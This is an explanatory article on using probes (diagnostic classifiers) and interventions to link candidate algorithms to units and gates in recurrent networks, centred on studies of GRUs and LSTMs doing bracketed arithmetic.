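# Using probes to link algorithms to gates and memory units in neural networks

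## What it means to link an algorithm to the parts of a network

A neural network consists of many simple numerical units and the weighted connections between them. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the steps the network should use to get from input to output, so researchers have to discover afterwards which steps it uses.

One tool for this is the probe, or diagnostic classifier, a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a larger network's internal activity. If a network adds up a column of figures by keeping a running total, the total so far should be recoverable from its activity after each figure, and researchers can use a probe to check whether it is. They must also find which units, gates or weights hold and update the total, and demonstrate that these parts do so. Researchers developed the method between 2016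 and 2019 on small networks that process sequences, and have since applied it to game-playing agents and large language models.

### Three levels of description

This field's distinction between a procedure and the machinery that runs it goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 proposed three levels for describing any information-processing system. The computational level describes the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level describes the steps and intermediate values that take it from input to output. The implementational level describes the physical or numerical parts that carry out those steps, which in a neural network are units, gates and weights.

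*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the levels with sorting a list of names. The computational description is "put the names in order." Bubble sort and merge sort are two algorithms for doing this. The implementation might be Python code on a laptop, C++ on a different computer, or a person shuffling index cards on a table.

Four name cards in the order Dora, Ben, Carl, Ann can be sorted alphabetically in different ways. Bubble sort goes along the row and swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order, so after one pass the row is Ben, Carl, Ann, Dora. Merge sort first sorts each half, which gives Ben, Dora, Ann, Carl, and then merges the halves. Both methods end with Ann, Ben, Carl, Dora, so the finished row doesn't show which one was used, but the intermediate rows do. Probing relies on the same idea, that algorithms with identical outputs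 can differ in the information they hold at intermediate steps.

The relation between levels is many-to-one. Chandaria and colleagues describe each higher level as a coarse-graining of the one below, which groups together all the lower-level states whose differences don't affect the higher level. A complete description of the machine therefore determines the algorithm, but different machines can run the same algorithm. Two neural networks that start training from different random weights may learn the same procedure and run it in quite different units, so a finding about unit 12 in one network need not apply to unit 12 in the other.

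### Where circuits belong

Most current work on the insides of networks concerns circuits. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, treat the network as a graph, with units as nodes and weighted connections as edges, and define a circuit as a subgraph that performs a coherent piece of computation. Recent authors disagree about whether an account of a circuit describes the algorithm or the implementation.

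Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, place the study of single units at the implementational level and circuit analysis at the algorithmic level, because circuit analysis tries to work out the procedure that groups of units carry out. In their example, a language model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a trace of its internal features shows it getting first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place circuits at the implementational level and reserve the algorithmic level for what can be inferred from behaviour, such as patterns of error. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, also locate the main strength of internal analysis at the implementational level, though they think it can reach the algorithmic level,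 as evidence from prompting can. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, place the processes and representations inside neural networks at the algorithmic level. Griffiths and McCoy are authors of both this paper and the one by Ku and colleagues.

Much of this looks like a disagreement about what the phrase "circuit analysis" covers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into two phases: first find the smallest part of the network responsible for a behaviour, then explain what algorithm that part runs. The first phase yields a list of components, which is an implementational result. The second yields a procedure. It seems more useful to sort claims by level than to sort methods. "Unit 12 has a strong connection to unit 40" is about implementation, and "the network keeps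 a running total" is about the algorithm. "Unit 12 holds the running total" links the two, and this is the kind of claim that needs the most evidence. (Ku and colleagues do concede that neural networks blur the line between the two levels, so some explanations may not sort cleanly at all.)

Research on modular addition shows the practical value of keeping the levels apart. Modular addition is addition around a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. According to Holtzman and Tan, one group fully worked out a small network that turns the sum into a rotation around a circle, and another group then found networks that used a different strategy. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels of abstraction. It argues that the circuits differ but that one more abstract solution covers them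 all. Even this paper uses the labels inconsistently, since its title includes the word "algorithm" but its text assigns the shared solution to Marr's computational level.

### Recurrent networks and their gates

The founding studies used recurrent networks. A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time and passes a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest version the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$ at step $t$ depends on the current input $\mathbf{x}_t$ and the previous hidden state:

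$$\mathbf{h}_t = \tanh(\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{U}\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}_t)$$

Here $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{U}$ are matrices of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned offset, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The same weights apply at every step. All the information the network keeps about earlier items has to be in $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$. That makes recurrent networks good subjects for this kind of study, because there is only one place to look for an algorithm's intermediate values. The drawback, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, is that compressing a long text into a vector of fixed size loses information. Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, have no recurrent hidden state and process the whole input together.

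The simple network also rewrites its entire state at every step, so a stored value tends to drift or vanish. Gates address this. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed afresh at each step, that scales how much information the network keeps, writes or outputs. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has two gates for each unit. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, define it as follows, with $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ for multiplication element by element:

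$$\mathbf{r}_t = \sigma(\mathbf{b}_r + \mathbf{U}_r\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{W}_r\mathbf{x}_t)$$

$$\mathbf{z}_t = \sigma(\mathbf{b}_z + \mathbf{U}_z\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{W}_z\mathbf{x}_t)$$

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t = \tanh(\mathbf{b}_h + \mathbf{U}_h(\mathbf{h}_{t-1} \odot \mathbf{r}_t) + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}_t)$$

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{h}_{t-1}\odot\mathbf{z}_t + \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t\odot(1-\mathbf{z}_t)$$

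The vector $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t$ is a proposed new state. The reset gate $\mathbf{r}_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into that proposal, and the update gate $\mathbf{z}_t$ mixes the proposal with the old state. Suppose a unit holds 0.8, the proposed value is −0.4 and the update gate is at 0.75. The new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, which is closer to the old value than to the proposed one.

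This last equation varies between papers. Other texts multiply the proposal by $\mathbf{z}_t$ and the old state by $1-\mathbf{z}_t$, so an update gate at 1 overwrites the old state, whereas in the notation of Hupkes and colleagues it keeps the old state. With the numbers above, the opposite convention gives −0.1 instead of 0.5. The two kinds of network can learn exactly the same things, but a statement like "the update gate stays near 1 inside the brackets" has opposite meanings in the two notations.

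The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is older; Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997. It has three gates, and it separates what a unit stores from what the unit shows to the rest of the network. The stored value sits in a memory cell $\mathbf{c}_t$. In the form now standard, the forget gate $\mathbf{f}_t$, input gate $\mathbf{i}_t$ and output gate $\mathbf{o}_t$ each have the same form as the GRU's gates, with their own weights, and the rest is:

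$$\tilde{\mathbf{c}}_t = \tanh(\mathbf{b}_c + \mathbf{U}_c\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{W}_c\mathbf{x}_t)$$

$$\mathbf{c}_t = \mathbf{f}_t\odot\mathbf{c}_{t-1} + \mathbf{i}_t\odot\tilde{\mathbf{c}}_t$$

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{o}_t\odot\tanh(\mathbf{c}_t)$$

| Gate | Near 0 | Near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRU reset, $\mathbf{r}$ | The unit's old value drops out of the proposed new state | The old value enters the proposal in full |
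| GRU update, $\mathbf{z}$ (as in Hupkes and colleagues) | The unit takes the proposed value | The unit keeps its old value |
| LSTM forget, $\mathbf{f}$ | The memory cell erases its old value | The memory cell keeps its old value |
| LSTM input, $\mathbf{i}$ | Nothing new enters the cell | The proposed value enters in full |
| LSTM output, $\mathbf{o}$ | The stored value stays hidden from other units | The stored value, squashed by tanh, passes out |

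Two differences between GRUs and LSTMs matter when looking for an algorithm inside them. In a GRU, the shares for keeping and writing always sum to 1, whereas an LSTM cell can keep all its contents and add something new in the same step. An LSTM can also hold a value in its memory cell for many steps with the output gate shut. The value is then absent from that unit's entry in $\mathbf{h}_t$, so a researcher who examined only the hidden state might miss it.

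### Looking at one cell at a time

Researchers tried to find procedures inside recurrent networks before probes existed. In the 1990s, Giles and colleagues grouped the hidden states of these networks into a limited set of discrete states. They described each network as a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents this work as an early alternative to circuits.

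Visual inspection was the immediate predecessor of probing. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) studied LSTMs that model text character by character. It found individual cells that tracked the length of a line, or whether the text was inside quotes or brackets, although the networks had not been explicitly trained to detect these features. *LSTMVis* (2016) introduced an interactive tool for the same kind of inspection and reported that some cells marked the start of web addresses.

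Karpathy and colleagues also plotted the fraction of time each gate spent left-saturated (below 0.1) and right-saturated (above 0.9). In the GRU notation above, a unit whose update gate is mostly right-saturated acts as a long-term memory. On the usual reading, a unit whose update and reset gates are both mostly left-saturated responds to the current input alone. Strictly, this requires every unit's reset gate to close, because each reset gate controls only its own unit's contribution to the proposals. These plots indicate how long a unit retains information, but not what that information is.

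The larger difficulty is that a quantity need not be stored in a single cell. Suppose a variable equals the sum of 25 units that vary independently and by equal amounts. Each unit then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$ with the variable and accounts for 4% of its variance. Plots of the individual units would show 25 noisy traces, none of which closely follows the variable, even though their sum recovers it exactly. A single unit can also contribute to several variables, so that its trace matches none of them. Brains present the same problem. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons.

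Hupkes and colleagues tried both kinds of plot on a GRU with only 15 hidden units, which is a very favourable case. They found clues about a few cells but reached no firm or quantitative conclusion about what the network was computing.

### What a probe is

Their answer was the diagnostic classifier, first presented at a workshop in 2016. If a network computes a quantity, or merely keeps track of it, it should be possible to extract that quantity from the network's internal states. So the researcher works out the value the quantity should have at each step and trains a small model to predict those values from the activations.

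More formally, let $\mathbf{a}_t$ be the vector of activations at a chosen place in the network at step $t$. It might be the hidden state, the memory cells or a set of gates. Let $v_t$ be the target variable, the value that some algorithm would hold at that step. A linear probe may only take a weighted sum of activations:

$$\hat{v}_t = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}_t + b$$

The researcher chooses $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to make the predictions $\hat{v}_t$ as close as possible to $v_t$ on a training set. (For a categorical variable, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and picks the category with the largest sum.) The network's weights stay fixed, because training them along with the probe might add the variable to a network that didn't already encode it. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out sequences. These should be whole sequences, because neighbouring steps of one sequence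 have nearly the same hidden state, and a probe could do well on held-out steps by memorizing their neighbours in the training set.

Hupkes and colleagues restricted the probe to a weighted sum because they wanted it to read out information that was already there, and a more powerful model might do the computation itself. In their network the output layer also took a weighted sum of the hidden state, so a linear probe had the same kind of access as the network's own next stage. That justification is weaker for gates, whose values take effect only after a multiplication and a further non-linear step. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that a non-linear probe might suit gates better, but would risk inferring features that the network never uses.

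Linear probes also work on transformers. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment by Bürger and colleagues (2024), who collected activations from the language model Llama-3-8B as it processed true and false statements. After some preliminary projection steps, a linear classifier on the layer 12 activations distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy on a test set. This kind of probe tests for a feature, meaning whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. Hupkes and colleagues saw that probes could also test a whole strategy, provided that someone could translate the strategy into a target value for every step. They explicitly placed this use of probes at Marr's algorithmic level.

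### From candidate algorithm to intervention

A full argument linking an algorithm to parts of a network has five steps. To see what each step involves, suppose an LSTM reads the prices of items in a shopping basket one at a time and must report at the end whether they total more than 20.

We write down candidate algorithms. The network might keep a running total, start from 20 and keep track of the money left, or store every price and add them all up at the end.

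**The target variables should be ones on which the candidates differ.** After prices of 4, 7 and 3, the running total is 14 and the money left is 6. Each is 20 minus the other, so if a linear probe can read one, a linear probe can also read the other, and comparing such probes can't separate these two candidates. The third candidate stores the prices separately, but a linear probe can add them by giving each a weight of 1, so it will find a running total even in a network that has never computed one. The order of the prices does separate storing from totalling, because a network that stores the list must distinguish 4, 7, 3 from 7, 4, 3, while a network that keeps only a total need not. The first price is therefore a good target variable.

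The researcher trains two probes on the same activations, one for the total and one for the first price, and scores both on held-out baskets. Because a high total makes a high first price more likely, the researcher compares the second probe with the best guess at the first price from the total alone, not with chance. If the probe does no better than that guess, the result supports the hypothesis that the network keeps a running total. If it does much better, the network has kept more than a total, though it may not use the extra information.

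Large weights in the probe suggest which units or gates might hold the variable, but weight can be split among correlated units or shift between them. The LSTM's equations imply that a cell holding a running total should have a forget gate that stays near 1, an input gate that opens when a price arrives, and a proposed value that rises with the price. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice between a single unit and a whole population as a separate hypothesis and testing it at both scales.

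All the evidence so far is correlational, and a variable that a probe can decode may play no part in the network's behaviour. An **intervention** deliberately changes internal activations to test whether they affect behaviour. The least precise kind is ablation, which sets a unit or group of units to zero, or to another fixed value such as its average, to see what the network can no longer do. Activation patching is more precise. It copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

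In the shopping case, patching can test whether a cell holds the running total. One basket begins 4, 7, 3 and another begins 2, 1, 3, for totals of 14 and 6. A further price of 7 brings the second basket to 13, well under the limit. The test copies the cell's value from the first run into the second just before the 7 arrives. If the cell holds the running total, the network should continue from 14, reach 21 and change its answer. If the cell holds only one price, the copy could raise the final sum by at most 6, to 19, and the answer would stay the same.

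Ablation could not have distinguished these cases, because losing a total and losing a stored price would both do damage. Hu and colleagues describe this as the gap between causal relevance and causal role, and their examples from neuroscience show that ablation can make a brain region seem more or less important than it is. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song, but song recovers after permanent damage to that region. The sudden silencing disrupted song by upsetting other circuits downstream. In mice preparing a movement, activity on one side of the motor cortex recovers after researchers briefly silence that side, because the other side restores it. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. An experimenter who silenced only one side might have concluded that it did not matter. Similarly, in language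 models, later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input.

Patching results can depend on the choice of the second input and the measure of success. Patching also cannot distinguish between candidates that differ only by relabelling. In the shopping example, copying the cell would change the answer in the same way if the cell held the money left (6 in the first basket and 14 in the second).

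## Nested arithmetic in a GRU

Researchers first used diagnostic classifiers on networks that did bracketed arithmetic. In *Diagnostic Classifiers*, Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) trained small GRUs on this task, wrote down two procedures the networks might be following, and used probes to choose between them. The paper by Hupkes and colleagues (2018) is the expanded journal version. In her doctoral thesis, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, Hupkes (2020) revised the hypothesis and then examined individual units and gates.

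The researchers used arithmetic as a simple stand-in for language. The meaning of a phrase depends on its words and how they are grouped, just as the value of a bracketed sum depends on its numbers and how they are grouped. With a sum, though, anyone can work out the correct value at every step.

### The task and the networks

The arithmetic language has 25 words: the integers from −10 to 10, plus, minus, and an opening and a closing bracket. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, so (5 − (2 + 3)) is a valid expression and 5 − 2 + 3 is not. An expression with nine numbers has eight operators and sixteen brackets, or 33 words in all.

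Each GRU turned every word into a pair of learned numbers and used them to update 15 hidden units. After the last word, a linear output layer computed the answer as a weighted sum of the units. Each network had fewer than 900 trainable parameters in total. Training used only the error in the final answer, with no feedback on intermediate values or on which brackets belong together.

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs and 20 simple recurrent networks without gates on expressions containing one, two, four, five or seven numbers, with 3,000 expressions of each length. They tested the networks on every length from one to nine, so lengths three, six, eight and nine were new. Most of the GRUs generalised well. Their error rose slowly with length and didn't jump at the lengths missing from training, as it would have if they had memorised particular patterns of brackets. Three of the simple networks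 failed even on expressions with three numbers, and the others had high errors. Hupkes later added 20 LSTMs, which did about as well as the GRUs.

### Two procedures

Both candidate algorithms read one word at a time, starting with a result of 0 and a mode of "add". Both also need a stack, a form of memory in which the last item stored is the first removed.

The **recursive strategy** works out each bracket separately and then combines the results:

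- At an opening bracket, store the current result and mode, then start again from 0 in add mode.
- At a plus or minus, set the mode to that operator.
- At a number, add it to the result or subtract it, depending on the mode.
- At a closing bracket, take back the last stored result and mode, and use that mode to combine the stored result with the one just finished.

The **cumulative strategy** adds or subtracts every number straight away and keeps one total for the whole expression:

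- At an opening bracket, store the current mode.
- At a minus, flip the mode. At a plus, do nothing.
- At a number, add it to the total or subtract it, depending on the mode.
- At a closing bracket, go back to the last stored mode.

(The 2016 paper calls this the incremental strategy.) Here are both procedures on (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), with the state after each word:

| Word | Recursive: result | Recursive: stored | Cumulative: total | Cumulative: mode | Cumulative: stored |
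|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 (+) | 0 | + | + |
| 5 | 5 | 0 (+) | 5 | + | + |
| − | 5 | 0 (+) | 5 | − | + |
| ( | 0 | 0 (+), 5 (−) | 5 | − | +, − |
| ( | 0 | 0 (+), 5 (−), 0 (+) | 5 | − | +, −, − |
| 2 | 2 | 0 (+), 5 (−), 0 (+) | 3 | − | +, −, − |
| − | 2 | 0 (+), 5 (−), 0 (+) | 3 | + | +, −, − |
| 3 | **−1** | 0 (+), 5 (−), 0 (+) | **6** | + | +, −, − |
| ) | −1 | 0 (+), 5 (−) | 6 | − | +, − |
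| + | −1 | 0 (+), 5 (−) | 6 | − | +, − |
| 7 | 6 | 0 (+), 5 (−) | −1 | − | +, − |
| ) | −1 | 0 (+) | −1 | − | + |
| ) | −1 | empty | −1 | + | empty |

Both strategies end at −1, but they hold different values after the word "3". The recursive strategy holds −1, which is 2 − 3, and the cumulative strategy holds 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3.

The cumulative strategy works because the sign of each number depends only on words that come before it. If $n_i$ is the $i$-th number and $s_i$ is +1 or −1 according to whether an even or odd number of minuses apply to it, then

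$$\text{answer} = \sum_i s_i n_i$$

and the cumulative total is this sum as far as the network has read.

Some expressions don't distinguish the two strategies. In a fully left-branching expression, such as ((((3 − 1) − −5) − 4) − 2), all the nesting is on the left, so the recursive strategy stores only zeros, and both strategies hold 3, 2, 7, 3 and 1 after the successive numbers. The strategies differ only when a bracket opens after an operator. The extreme case is a fully right-branching expression, such as (3 + (4 − (5 + (1 + −3)))).

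A GRU can in principle implement a stack. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) constructs a GRU by hand that checks nested brackets of $n$ kinds by storing the whole stack in one number $s$. Opening a bracket of kind $i$ replaces $s$ with $(s + 2i)/(2n+1)$, and closing it replaces $s$ with $(2n+1)s - 2i$. With two kinds of bracket, opening kind 1 and then kind 2 takes $s$ from 0 to 0.4 to 0.88, and closing them takes it back to 0.4 and then 0. This requires high precision, because every level of nesting divides the earlier contents by five, so after eight levels the first item makes a difference of only a few millionths. Hupkes and colleagues had already objected to older hand-built networks on these grounds. A stack of past results would need even more precision, since each entry could be any of dozens of numbers.

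### What the probes recovered

The probes were linear and read the 15 hidden units after every word. One was trained to predict the recursive result, another the cumulative total, and a third the cumulative mode.

The probe predicted the cumulative values far better than the recursive ones. Over 5,000 nine-number expressions, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative total and at 0.52 with the recursive result. Accuracy for the mode was between 0.98 and 1.0 on expressions of up to five numbers and 0.93 on expressions of nine.

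The 0.95 alone doesn't rule out the recursive strategy. After the "3" in the table, a network following that strategy would hold a stored 5, a current −1, and a stored instruction to subtract. Those are enough to work out the cumulative total, since 5 − (−1) = 6. But this requires applying the stored sign to the current value, and a linear probe can't multiply one activation by another, so it should predict the total poorly unless the network happened to store its values with the signs already applied. A network following the cumulative strategy no longer has the 5, so the −1 can't in general be recovered from it. The cumulative hypothesis therefore predicts a high score on the total and a low score on the recursive result, and the low score provides much of the evidence.

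The mode result looks even stronger. Two minuses cancel, so the mode depends on whether an odd or even number of them is in force. A weighted sum cannot work this out from separate records of each minus, so the network must have done that step itself. The probe's score also doesn't look like the product of a simple rule such as "go by the last operator". In the expression Hupkes works through, ((−2 − (6 − ((8 + (−3 − 10)) − (−2 − 10)))) − (1 − −8)), the last operator matches the mode after only 20 of the 33 words.

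The 0.52 is harder to interpret for two reasons. First, the recursive and cumulative targets coincide on left-branching stretches, so even a purely cumulative network would show some correlation with the recursive result. Second, a linear probe can miss a number that the network encodes. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tried several kinds of probe on the results of arithmetic in a language model. The linear probe did poorly at predicting the model's own output, while logistic and small neural-network probes reached about 92% accuracy on the same activations. A GRU might similarly hold the recursive result in a form that a linear probe can't recover. Hupkes addresses worries about the choice of probe by comparing hypotheses using the same kind of probe, but this helps only if the network would have stored both quantities in equally readable form.

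The fit was also imperfect in a way that the correlation doesn't show. The cumulative total changes only at numbers, not at brackets or operators, but the probe's predictions changed at every word. Hupkes and colleagues took this as a sign that the network takes in information more gradually than the written procedure does. Some drift is unsurprising in a GRU, because the update gate never quite reaches 1, so every word changes the state a little. The smooth curves are equally consistent with this drift and with a network that spreads each addition over several words. Veldhoen and colleagues also found relatively high errors for the total on one-number expressions and for the mode on two-number expressions, which should be the easiest cases.

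### Trouble on the right

The largest mismatch came on right-branching expressions. The cumulative probes did very well on left-branching expressions of nine numbers and badly on right-branching ones.

Veldhoen and colleagues (2016) call this consistent with their hypothesis, because left-branching expressions allow strictly local processing and right-branching ones don't. Hupkes and colleagues (2018) call it inconsistent. The written procedure supports the 2018 reading, because right-branching expressions should be easier for a network that follows it. In (3 + (4 − (5 + (1 + −3)))), all the closing brackets come after the last number, so the stored modes never affect the result. In a left-branching expression, the procedure fetches a stored mode after every closing bracket but the last and then uses it.

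The recursive strategy predicts the observed difficulty better. It must store 3, 4 and 5 until the brackets close on the right-branching expression above, but it stores only zeros on a left-branching one. So the preferred candidate fits worst on the expressions where the two candidates differ most.

A less damaging explanation is that the GRU follows the cumulative strategy but makes sign errors along the way. It also answered right-branching expressions badly, and the probes had the *correct* totals as their targets, so they may have scored poorly because the network's own running total was wrong. Checking whether the probe's last predictions match the network's wrong answers could separate the possibilities, but neither paper reports that comparison.

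Reading from left to right seems to be part of the cause. Hupkes and colleagues also trained networks whose wiring follows the brackets of each expression, which forces them to be recursive. Those networks got worse with deeper nesting, whether it was on the left or the right.

Paperno (2018), in *Limitations in learning an interpreted language with recurrent models*, found a starker version of the asymmetry in LSTMs with 256 hidden units. The task was to work out which of four people a phrase refers to, given who is whose friend, child, parent and enemy. On left-branching phrases such as "Ann's child's friend", the LSTM scored 100% at every length tested, from three content words to seven, provided that training introduced longer phrases at the right pace. On right-branching phrases such as "the friend of the child of Ann", it never scored meaningfully above the 25% expected from guessing.

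The difference in severity makes sense given what a left-to-right reader has to remember. After "Ann's child's", it needs to remember only one person. After "the friend of the child of", it needs to remember a mapping from people to people, and with four people there are 256 possible mappings. Arithmetic requires less memory than that. After "(3 − (4 −", the expression equals −1 plus whatever follows, so the reader needs only a total and a sign.

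### A stack used only after a minus

Hupkes revised the hypothesis in 2020 to account for the easy left-branching cases. The probes had shown that the hidden state carries the mode, but not how the network computes it. The original procedure stores a mode at every opening bracket, while her alternative starts storing only when a bracket follows a minus. In a left-branching expression, brackets never follow a minus, so the stack stays empty and the network can rely on the latest operator alone.

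This version requires the network to track minus scope (whether the current word falls under at least one minus) and the number of brackets that must still close before no minus applies. In (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), minus scope turns on at the first minus and stays on through the 7. The bracket count rises to 1 and then 2 as the two inner brackets open, drops to 1 after the 3, and reaches 0 after the 7.

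Probes recovered minus scope from virtually all the networks, both GRUs and LSTMs, and predicted the bracket count with very low error. Further probes could detect when a word was under two or more minuses. Hupkes concludes that the networks approximate the cumulative strategy with a shortcut that uses a stack only when a minus occurs.

These probes are weaker evidence for the short cut than they might seem. If a network stored a mode at every bracket, a weighted sum with a threshold could still detect minus scope by checking for a stored "subtract" anywhere in the stack. The two versions differ on brackets with no minus before them. After "((((", the original procedure has four items stored and the short cut has none. A probe for the number of open brackets, scored only on words outside the scope of any minus, would test this difference directly. The best evidence for the short cut so far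 is the behavioural finding that left-branching expressions are easy.

Hupkes's concluding chapter describes the short cut differently, as counting the embedded minus signs without an elaborate stack, but a plain count isn't enough. After the word "4", the expressions (1 − ((2 + (3 + 4)) + 5)) and (1 + ((2 − (3 + 4)) + 5)) both have four open brackets and one minus in force. Two brackets then close in each, and the 5 has to be subtracted in the first expression and added in the second. The network must therefore track where the minus is, which the bracket count provides. With several nested minuses it would need one such count for each, and that list of counts would be a stack.

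### One unit for minus scope

All of this is at the algorithmic level. To find out which units carry minus scope, Hupkes first looked at the probe's weights for the best GRU and the best LSTM. In both, several units had large weights, which suggested that the variable was spread across them.

She then ran a masking test. It takes the trained probe, sets all its weights but one to zero, and measures how well the remaining weight predicts minus scope alone. In both networks a single unit turned out to predict it almost perfectly. Hupkes suggests several reasons why other units might still have had large weights: they could be leftovers from earlier stages of training, they could make the network more robust, or they could serve related functions. (The next section describes a similar finding in a much larger LSTM, where single units carry grammatical number.)

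The masking applies only to the probe and doesn't change how the network runs, so this isn't an ablation. It shows where minus scope can be read, but not whether the network reads it from there. The LSTM result is further limited because the probe received the hidden state but not the memory cells.

The weights-first approach would have been misleading here, which seems like the most useful practical lesson. A probe gives weight to any unit that even slightly improves its predictions, so it can put large weights on six units even when one unit encodes the variable almost alone.

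### Probing the gates

Hupkes also trained probes on the gates of the best GRU to predict minus scope, the bracket count, the mode, whether the mode was about to switch, and the running total. Since gates control how much information passes, she expected them to reflect things like the mode but saw no reason for them to carry the total.

Probes could read minus scope and the bracket count from the gates much more easily than the mode, and could hardly read the total at all. They did better on the update gate than on the reset gate for every variable. Unlike with the hidden units, no single gate predicted minus scope well. Hupkes takes the first result as support for the revised hypothesis, in which the network computes the mode from minus scope and the bracket count.

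Raw accuracies for scope and mode aren't directly comparable, and part of the gap between them may come from how common each answer is. In the 33-word expression above, roughly three-quarters of the words are under some minus, so a probe that always predicted "yes" for scope would score about 75%. Always predicting the more common mode would score 58%.

The success on minus scope is also not very surprising. Minus scope was in the hidden state, and each gate is a weighted sum of the previous hidden state and the current word, squashed into the range from 0 to 1. Fifteen different weighted sums of fifteen units will usually preserve most of the information in those units, whether or not the network uses it there, so we should expect to find traces of minus scope in the gates.

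The total could be read from the hidden state but not from the gates. Perhaps the weights leading into the gates ignore the total, which would be a sensible division of labour. Or perhaps the squashing destroys it, because a gate that sits close to 0 or 1 can preserve a yes-or-no fact but loses most of the detail in a graded quantity. Hupkes and colleagues had found that some of the update gates spent a substantial share of the time above 0.9, so the second explanation is plausible. A probe on the weighted sums before squashing would show which explanation is right.

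Hupkes attributes the spread of scope information across gates to the GRU's wiring. A hidden unit can send its value to every gate, but a gate affects only one hidden unit, so each gate must receive the information separately. This explanation is right for update gates but weaker for reset gates, because a reset gate scales one unit's old value, which then feeds into the candidate values of all the units.

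The masking test may also exaggerate how widely information is spread across gates. Suppose three gates each equal 1 under a minus and 0 elsewhere, so each one encodes minus scope perfectly. A probe might give each gate a weight of 10 and use an offset of −15, for a score of +15 under a minus and −15 elsewhere. If two of the gates are masked but the offset is kept, the score is −5 under a minus and −15 elsewhere, so the probe never detects a minus. Hidden units can avoid this problem because they range from −1 to 1, and a variable coded as −1 and 1 needs no offset. If Hupkes kept the offset when masking, the test itself could have produced some of the contrast between local units and distributed gates. Training a separate probe on each gate would avoid the problem.

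A linear probe is also harder to justify on gates than on the hidden state, because gates act through multiplication. Even a perfect probe score would not show what the gate does, which is the most important part of a gate-level account. Under the cumulative strategy, a number should change the total, a bracket should leave it unchanged, and the same number should change it in opposite directions in add mode and subtract mode. It would be more informative to compare each gate's value on the same word in the two modes and see which hidden units change as a result.

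### How much the output layer explains

The output layer reads out the answer linearly, so the high score for the cumulative total may reflect the network's strategy or just the fact that its last layer is linear.

Some of the probe's accuracy must come from the end of the expression. Once the last number has arrived, only closing brackets remain, and the cumulative total already equals the final answer. In a fully right-branching expression of nine numbers, this is true for the last nine of the 33 words. A network that keeps its answer steady over those words will score well on them, because the probe's target is the value that the output layer will produce.

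The linear output layer also makes the cumulative strategy easy to learn. If each number shifts the state by an amount proportional to itself, with the right sign, then the output layer's weighted sum will match the running total after each number, with no extra mechanism. This was good reason to expect the cumulative strategy before anyone trained a probe.

A linear output layer doesn't force the network to keep a running total. Training used only the state after the last word, and the recursive strategy also has the answer by then. A network could have kept 5 and −1 separate until the bracket closed. The gap between 0.95 and 0.52 has to come mostly from the middle of expressions, where the output layer plays no part in training. The output layer explains even less about how the network encodes the mode, because the mode is never part of the output. A plot in the 2018 paper shows a unit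 that changed sharply whenever the mode changed and had almost no weight in the output layer, as expected if the network stores the mode separately from the total.

A simple check would have been to apply the network's own output layer after every word, instead of a trained probe. If its output matched the running total partway through an expression, the total would be encoded in the direction from which the network reads its answer. Researchers now routinely do this with language models and call it the "logit lens". The arithmetic studies also lacked baselines from an untrained network or arbitrary control labels, which later became standard.

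### What an intervention would add

None of these studies intervened on the arithmetic networks. Hupkes concludes that even a very simple probe may not reveal whether the network uses the information the probe finds, and recommends interventions to confirm it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses linear probes to look for the carries in column addition, and likewise cautions that a successful probe shows that a carry can be recovered, not that the model uses it to answer.

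An obvious first test would have been to change the single unit that tracks minus scope. In (5 − (2 + 3)), the running total is 3 after the network reads "2". Just before the final 3, an experimenter could set the unit to its usual value outside any minus. If the network relies on that unit, it should add the 3 and answer 6 instead of 0. If the answer stays at 0, the network gets the sign from somewhere else.

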